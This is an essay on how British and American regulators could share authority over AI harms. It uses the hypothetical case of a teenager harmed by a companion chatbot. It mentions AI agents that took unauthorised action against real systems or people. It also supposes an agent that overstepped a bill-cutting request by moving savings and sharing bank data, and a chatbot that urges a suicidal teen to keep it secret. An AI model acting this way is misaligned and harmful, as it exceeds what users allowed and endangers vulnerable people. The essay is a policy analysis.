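Britain has no general AI law and no AI regulator with powers. It relies on its existing regulators. Four of them cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, which oversees broadcasting, telecoms and online safety.

The forum suits harms that cross regulators' boundaries. Suppose a British customer asks an AI agent to cut her household bills, and it moves her savings into a risky product, passes her bank statements to a price-comparison site and signs her up to a subscription she can't cancel. The financial, data-protection and consumer regulators are each responsible for part of this. If they talk to each other, she may have to explain the problem only once, and the agent's maker is less likely to receive contradictory instructions.

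But cooperation can only combine powers that the members already have. In April 2026 the forum warned that AI agents were outpacing existing oversight and making liability and consent less clear, as MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports. Companies were asking for closer coordination and for rules that depend on how much autonomy an agent has. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions on general-purpose AI, in two statutes about online safety and crime, and none of them puts a duty on the maker of a model.

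Most of the government's knowledge of advanced models is in a separate body, the AI Security Institute. CNN's comparison implies it has about 90 staff, three times as many as its American counterpart, and Associated Press figures imply a budget of roughly $80 million, eight times as large. People in the industry widely regard it as the best government tester in the world, but it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

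The institute has done useful work with knowledge alone. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people. The disclosure gave other governments and the companies something concrete to work on, and the American centre no longer publishes equivalent findings. But the institute could not have ordered a developer to fix the model, and none of the forum's four members could have done so solely because the model was dangerous.

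## How could authority over AI harms be assigned, and what do the earlier cases say about each way?

Britain's AI Security Institute can find a dangerous model but can't make anyone fix it. American proposals to close that gap follow five main designs. Existing agencies could each handle AI in their own field, Congress could create a new agency, a technical body could advise agencies that enforce, private certifiers could check companies under federal supervision, or the states could regulate AI. Bills in Congress usually mix two or three of these designs, and most address catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon. This section tests each design on a harm that affects people one at a time and has already affected some.

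### A teenager and a companion chatbot

A companion chatbot plays a character and keeps up a relationship with its user, sometimes for months. Character.AI, one of the best-known services, lets people create and share characters. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists among them celebrities, cartoon figures and characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

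In 2024 the mother of a fourteen-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide sued Character.ai. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Other families sued after their teenagers died or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In 2025 a federal judge let the first case go ahead, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

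Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that in 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty attorneys general told the court that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia later opposed the sale of users' data. In early December Character.AI announced a bid of more than $32 million for the platform, subject to the court's approval, and said the sale would exclude under-18s' accounts and data.

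Suppose Maya, a fifteen-year-old in California, talks every night to a chatbot that plays an older friend. She has stopped seeing her real friends and sleeps badly. One night she types that she would rather not be alive, and the chatbot replies that she should keep that between them. Her parents don't know about any of this. The company has a record of every word, though perhaps nobody there has read it.

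### Existing agencies, each in its own field

Under this design, the FDA regulates medical AI, NHTSA regulates self-driving cars, and no agency regulates AI in general. Trump administration officials argue for it on the grounds that AI touches so many industries. Its main advantage is that the agencies already know the harms. Judges are also more willing to accept an existing agency's authority over a new cause of a familiar harm than over an entirely new field.

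Two federal agencies have some claim to authority over Maya's case. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's owner, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from keeping users engaged. It used its power to conduct studies, which lets it demand answers from companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. The FTC can therefore learn about a harm before it has a case to bring, which the CFTC could not do with FTX.

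If the company told parents the app was safe for teenagers while knowing it wasn't, the FTC could call that deceptive. If it promised nothing, the FTC would have to call the practice unfair, which requires a substantial injury. Under a 1980 policy, the FTC does not ordinarily count emotional harm alone as substantial injury. A suicide attempt would qualify, but six months of growing isolation might not, even though that is when intervention would be most useful.

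The FDA employs people who know far more about suicide risk, but it has no jurisdiction over a company that sells Maya's chatbot as entertainment, with no medical purpose. A character that calls itself a therapist is a harder case, because a user may have written the claim while the company only hosts it. In November 2025 the FDA's outside advisers discussed AI products meant to treat mental illness, which Maya's chatbot is not.

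The FDA could argue, as it did about cigarettes in 1996, that a company that designs a companion chatbot to create dependence intends that dependence. If the argument succeeded, the company would have to show that the chatbot was safe and effective, and it couldn't show effectiveness because the chatbot doesn't treat anything. The FDA would then have to ban companion chatbots or act as if the standard didn't apply, which is roughly the choice it faced with cigarettes in 2000.

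The FTC has the wider power, the FDA has more of the knowledge, and neither is responsible for all of Maya's problem. Someone filmed by a neighbour's drone is in much the same position.

One remedy is to make the agencies work together. Freeman and Rossi recommend statutes that require agencies to interact, formal agreements between them, and joint policymaking, because they think merging agencies or abolishing some of their functions won't solve the problems of shared authority. In 2010, for example, the EPA and NHTSA issued joint standards for cars' greenhouse gases and fuel economy, so that carmakers did not face two unrelated sets of rules.

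A statute can require an agency to ask another's opinion, to answer that opinion in public, or, most strongly, to get the other's consent before it acts. The Controlled Substances Act takes the strongest form by giving the health secretary a veto. For companion chatbots, Congress could require the FTC to consult the health department on what puts a suicidal teenager at risk, and to publish its reasons if it rejects the advice. Maya's parents, or a judge, could then see whether the FTC had ignored better-informed advice.

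Congress often doesn't require agencies to work together. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of how agencies make policy together, cites a count by Farhang and Yaver in which the average law gave authority to almost three executive agencies. It adds that most joint policymaking is voluntary. But Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that statutes requiring coordination can blur who is accountable and loosen the president's control over the agencies. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, expects that legislators will always have to choose between combining decisions and keeping them separate.

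Consultation also works only after some agency has accepted responsibility for the problem. The FAA could have consulted the FTC about cameras on drones at any time, but it had decided that privacy wasn't its job.

### A new agency

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body the same year, and Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch proposed a commission for digital platforms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government stop a release.

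A new agency wouldn't have an older mission to put first. The CFTC treats gambling harm as a distraction from regulating derivatives, whereas Congress created the FDA's tobacco centre to deal with one harm, and its staff learned how smokers and teenagers behave because they had no other job. Congress can also write the legal standard and the agency's powers together. For cases like Maya's, it could require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users under 18, and let inspectors read conversation records with names removed.

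Whether a new agency would do any of this depends on how Congress defines its subject. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan's support, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving a frontier model. The definition covers only certain causes, such as a model helping with a weapon, acting without human oversight or escaping control. If sixty teenagers died over two years after talking to the same chatbot, their deaths would not meet the definition because they did not happen in a single incident.

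That is a reasonable boundary for a bill about catastrophes, but voters and other agencies may wrongly assume that the new office handles all AI harms. If Congress set up an agency to prevent catastrophes and later told it to regulate companion chatbots too, the agency might treat Maya much as the CFTC treats its gamblers.

A new agency would also be slow to get started. Congress took nine years to replace the FDA's tobacco rule, and the tobacco centre took another fourteen to publish a strategic plan. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can fire the head of a new commission at will, so its independence would depend on who held office. An AI regulator's work would overlap with that of almost every existing regulator. The FDA, for example, would still review software that looks for tumours, so Congress would need the consultation rules anyway.

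### A technical body that advises the enforcers

Very few people can test an advanced model properly, and having twenty agencies compete for them would be wasteful. CAISI could employ them and share its findings with whichever agency has the power to act. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would have CAISI evaluate frontier models for three years. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation of AI* puts the funding at $300 million. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, about ten times CAISI's present allocation. The House Science Committee has advanced a separate bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

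OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal rules that rely mainly on a compulsory CAISI evaluation before a model is released. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that CAISI could not block a release under the plan, and that a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. If CAISI could finish five evaluations a month and companies submitted eight, three models a month would be released untested, and a developer with something to hide would benefit from submitting in a busy month.

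Tobacco law has the opposite default. A new product must wait for the FDA even when its review is late, which kept safer products from smokers while importers sold illegal ones. When a safety test misses its deadline, someone has to bear the consequences of the delay, and Congress should deliberately choose who.

NHTSA's use of NASA is the best evidence for borrowing expertise from another agency. It also showed that a company may not hand over everything and that officials may overstate what the experts found.

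CAISI could help Maya a good deal if asked. Its testers could simulate thousands of distressed teenagers in conversations lasting weeks, and count how often the chatbot pointed them towards help and how often it encouraged secrecy. The FTC or a state could use those figures as evidence. But simulated teenagers differ from real ones, so the testers would need records of real conversations too, which companies have good reason to withhold. The testers would also have no standard of their own to apply. The design needs a second agency that must respond publicly to the findings, because otherwise they could be ignored.

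### Private certifiers under a federal agency

Stockbrokers in the United States answer mainly to a private organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them, all under SEC supervision. Such a body is called a self-regulatory organisation. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposed one for AI in April, and Google adopted the structure in its own plan in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, then argued for it, and *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the idea as gaining momentum.

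Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was also considering plans for an independent regulator with input from the industry. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, work on it then stopped.

The attraction is speed and knowledge. A private body can pay industry salaries and rewrite its tests every few months without going through federal rulemaking, while a federal agency keeps the last word. The history of the securities industry suggests that this balance is hard to hold, as Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, argues for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank:

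1. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door".
2. The Maloney Act extended the arrangement to dealers who traded outside the exchanges, and their association later became FINRA.
3. The exchanges and dealers did not police themselves well enough, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change their rules.
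4. The SEC went on tightening its supervision, until the private bodies did much of the daily work under rules that the government increasingly decided.

The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving private parties unsupervised power to coerce others. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case, because a broker can hardly do business without being a member. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free markets, objects to a similar body for AI on constitutional grounds. If a private body could keep a model off the market, the same problem would arise with billions of dollars at stake. Frazier argues that closer federal supervision would solve the constitutional problem but bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

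He would split the job among separate private evaluators specialising in cyber or biological risks, each under an existing agency that knows the field, with CAISI setting minimum tests for them all. Only the government could fine a company or stop a release. This is probably the most careful of the private proposals, and he admits that companies would shop for the most lenient evaluator. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which he suggests as a supervisor, has no direct enforcement powers, so Congress would have to add them. It's also unclear which evaluator would be responsible for Maya's chatbot.

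The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Under Secretary license several competing verifiers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would have full access to records and staff, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have fourteen days to say what it would fix, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like the tobacco standard, it lists the factors to weigh but leaves someone else to decide how much each one counts.

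The company chooses its own verifier, so a verifier that demands expensive changes in a tenth of its reports will win more customers than one that demands them in half, even if both are honest. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage bonds paid them for ratings, and they rated many of those bonds too highly. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives verifiers a good reason to report every weakness they find, but the government still needs people who can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

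Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks the order is wrong. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the government should examine companies first and hand the work over gradually, because no independent market for such checks exists yet. In the group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the government eventually assigns the verifiers, which would remove their incentive to please the customer. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five leading developers, government testers might be both faster and more independent. Steele (2026), who draws on the history of financial crises in an article for the Roosevelt Institute, sees only a narrow role for self-regulation.

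Private checking had mixed results in the earlier cases. Exchanges certified their own football contracts as lawful, and the CFTC allowed the contracts to trade. An outside audit worked at LedgerX, but CFTC staff were also checking, and the company was small and its business simple.

A verifier with full access could know more about Maya than any outsider in the other designs. But the FRONTIER Act would not require it to look, because one teenager's death does not count as a catastrophic risk.

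### The states

State lawmakers have gone furthest on companion chatbots. New York requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. California's law, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement. It also requires regular reminders to minors that they are talking to a machine, and lets injured people sue. Illinois bars companies from providing therapy by AI without a licensed professional. These standards fit the harm better than anything in federal law, but California's reminders are required only if the company knows the user is a minor, and Maya may have entered a false birth year.

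Attorneys general can also use general consumer law. Several states began investigating Character.AI after a child had died and a parent had sued in 2024, and they found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. State enforcers usually act only after harm has occurred because they learn of it through complaints. They also have little means of testing a model themselves.

The bankruptcy shows a limit of lawsuits, because a filing pauses most private cases and anyone with a claim must share what is left with the company's other creditors. Governments can generally go on enforcing safety and consumer laws, but they can't simply collect any money they are awarded. If the service changes hands, a settlement with the old company may not protect its users, while a statute like California's applies to whoever runs it.

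Companies object to complying with many different laws. In announcing the FRONTIER Act, Congressman Jay Obernolte's office quoted Representative Scott Peters in favour of uniform standards over a patchwork of fifty states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found less variety among the states than that suggests. By June 2026 the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, and the laws that passed mostly mirrored what the companies already did, so the states have so far experimented mainly with light rules.

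Whether they can continue is one of the main disputes in Congress. The Great American AI Act would displace state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists as examples California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its watermarking law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the draft could also displace three state laws on frontier developers but would leave companion-chatbot laws alone. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

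The FRONTIER Act at least gives state attorneys general a part. They could opt in to receive incident reports, and they could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended, even if the federal case was weaker.

| Design | Who would know about Maya | Who could act | On what standard |
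|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agencies | The FTC, if it demanded the company's records | The FTC, or the FDA if the maker intended a medical use | Unfair or deceptive practices, or safe and effective |
| New agency | Its inspectors, if Congress covered harm to individuals | The agency | Whatever duty Congress wrote |
| Technical body | Its testers, from simulated conversations | Another agency or a state | None of its own |
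| Private certifiers | A verifier with full access, if it had to look | The supervising agency | Catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act, which leaves Maya out |
| States | An attorney general, usually after a complaint | The attorney general, or her family in court | Chatbot laws, consumer law and product liability |

### How AI differs from cigarettes and cars

A cigarette stays the same after the FDA reviews it, but Maya's chatbot friend can change overnight and may become safer or more dangerous without anyone selling a new product. A company could release and replace several generations of a model in the time the FDA takes to complete an average tobacco review. A certificate for one version would soon be out of date, so regulators have more to gain from checking how a company tests and monitors its models than from approving each one.

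Cigarettes also have one use, whereas the same AI model may run Maya's companion, summarise a hospital's notes and help a criminal write malicious code. An agency that regulates the model can't understand all these settings, and one with expertise in a single setting can't easily change the model, so some division of authority is unavoidable.

Companies in the earlier cases kept secrets too. Cigarette companies denied what they knew about nicotine, and Toyota's critics read its code in a secure room. But NHTSA could buy a Camry and test it. AI companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them, and sometimes never release them, so a regulator may have nothing to buy. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The government would then rely on the companies for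 its information, roughly as NASA did with Toyota.

### Questions for a legislator

The cases suggest six questions to ask of any bill that assigns authority over an AI harm.

1. Does the definition follow the product's form or the harm? Sports contracts show the trouble with form, since the same $60 bet has a different regulator depending on the seller's registration. Synthetic nicotine escaped the Tobacco Control Act in a similar way until Congress amended it. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is also a matter of form. The Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing. On the other side, companies need to know in advance whether a law covers them, and a threshold tells them. The FTC's unfairness test follows the harm, and nobody can say for certain how it applies to Maya.

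2. Does the legal standard fit? The FDA lost its 1996 rule because the drug standard would have forced a ban on cigarettes, and Congress solved that in 2009 with a new test. A good standard doesn't guarantee action, however. The menthol and nicotine rules failed under the new test, and the CFTC has a broad public-interest standard that it chooses to read narrowly.

3. Is there money, and does it grow with the work? The tobacco centre had its own fees from the start and could hire over a thousand people. The CFTC took on sports contracts with no new source of income. But the tobacco fees left out e-cigarettes, which became most of the work, and in 2025 the centre had hundreds of millions of dollars that its department would not let it spend. The FRONTIER Act's registration fee would cover only the cost of the register, so the money to supervise verifiers would have to come from elsewhere.

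4. Whom must the agency consult, and must it answer them? The Oregon case supports a strong duty, because the Attorney General had ruled on a medical question, apparently without asking anyone outside the Justice Department. The FAA supports it too. NHTSA cuts the other way, since it went to NASA without any statute telling it to, though only after a scandal. For companion chatbots the list should include people who treat suicidal teenagers as well as people who test models.

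5. Which state powers does the bill displace, and does a federal rule replace them? If the exchanges win in court, 18-year-olds everywhere will be able to place bets that many states forbid them, and no federal rule will fill the gap. Newton lost its drone ban to an agency that had declined to protect privacy. The 1974 futures law is the best case for preemption, because states had tried to apply gambling laws to ordinary futures and the CFTC had a working system to put in their place. Overriding state laws on companion chatbots now would look much more like sports betting than like wheat.

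6. When does someone review the assignment? The CFTC put off defining "gaming" in 2011 and left it for fifteen years, while the market grew up around the missing definition. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary review the rules every year and the thresholds every two, which helps with the rules but leaves the same official judging their own job. The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act would bring the question back to Congress. The tobacco fees are a reason for caution, since they never expire and so give the industry less chance to bargain. Congress also misses deadlines. A bill can allow for that by letting the preemption of state law lapse on the review date while the companies' duties continue, so that the companies, which want one national rule, have a reason to press Congress to act.
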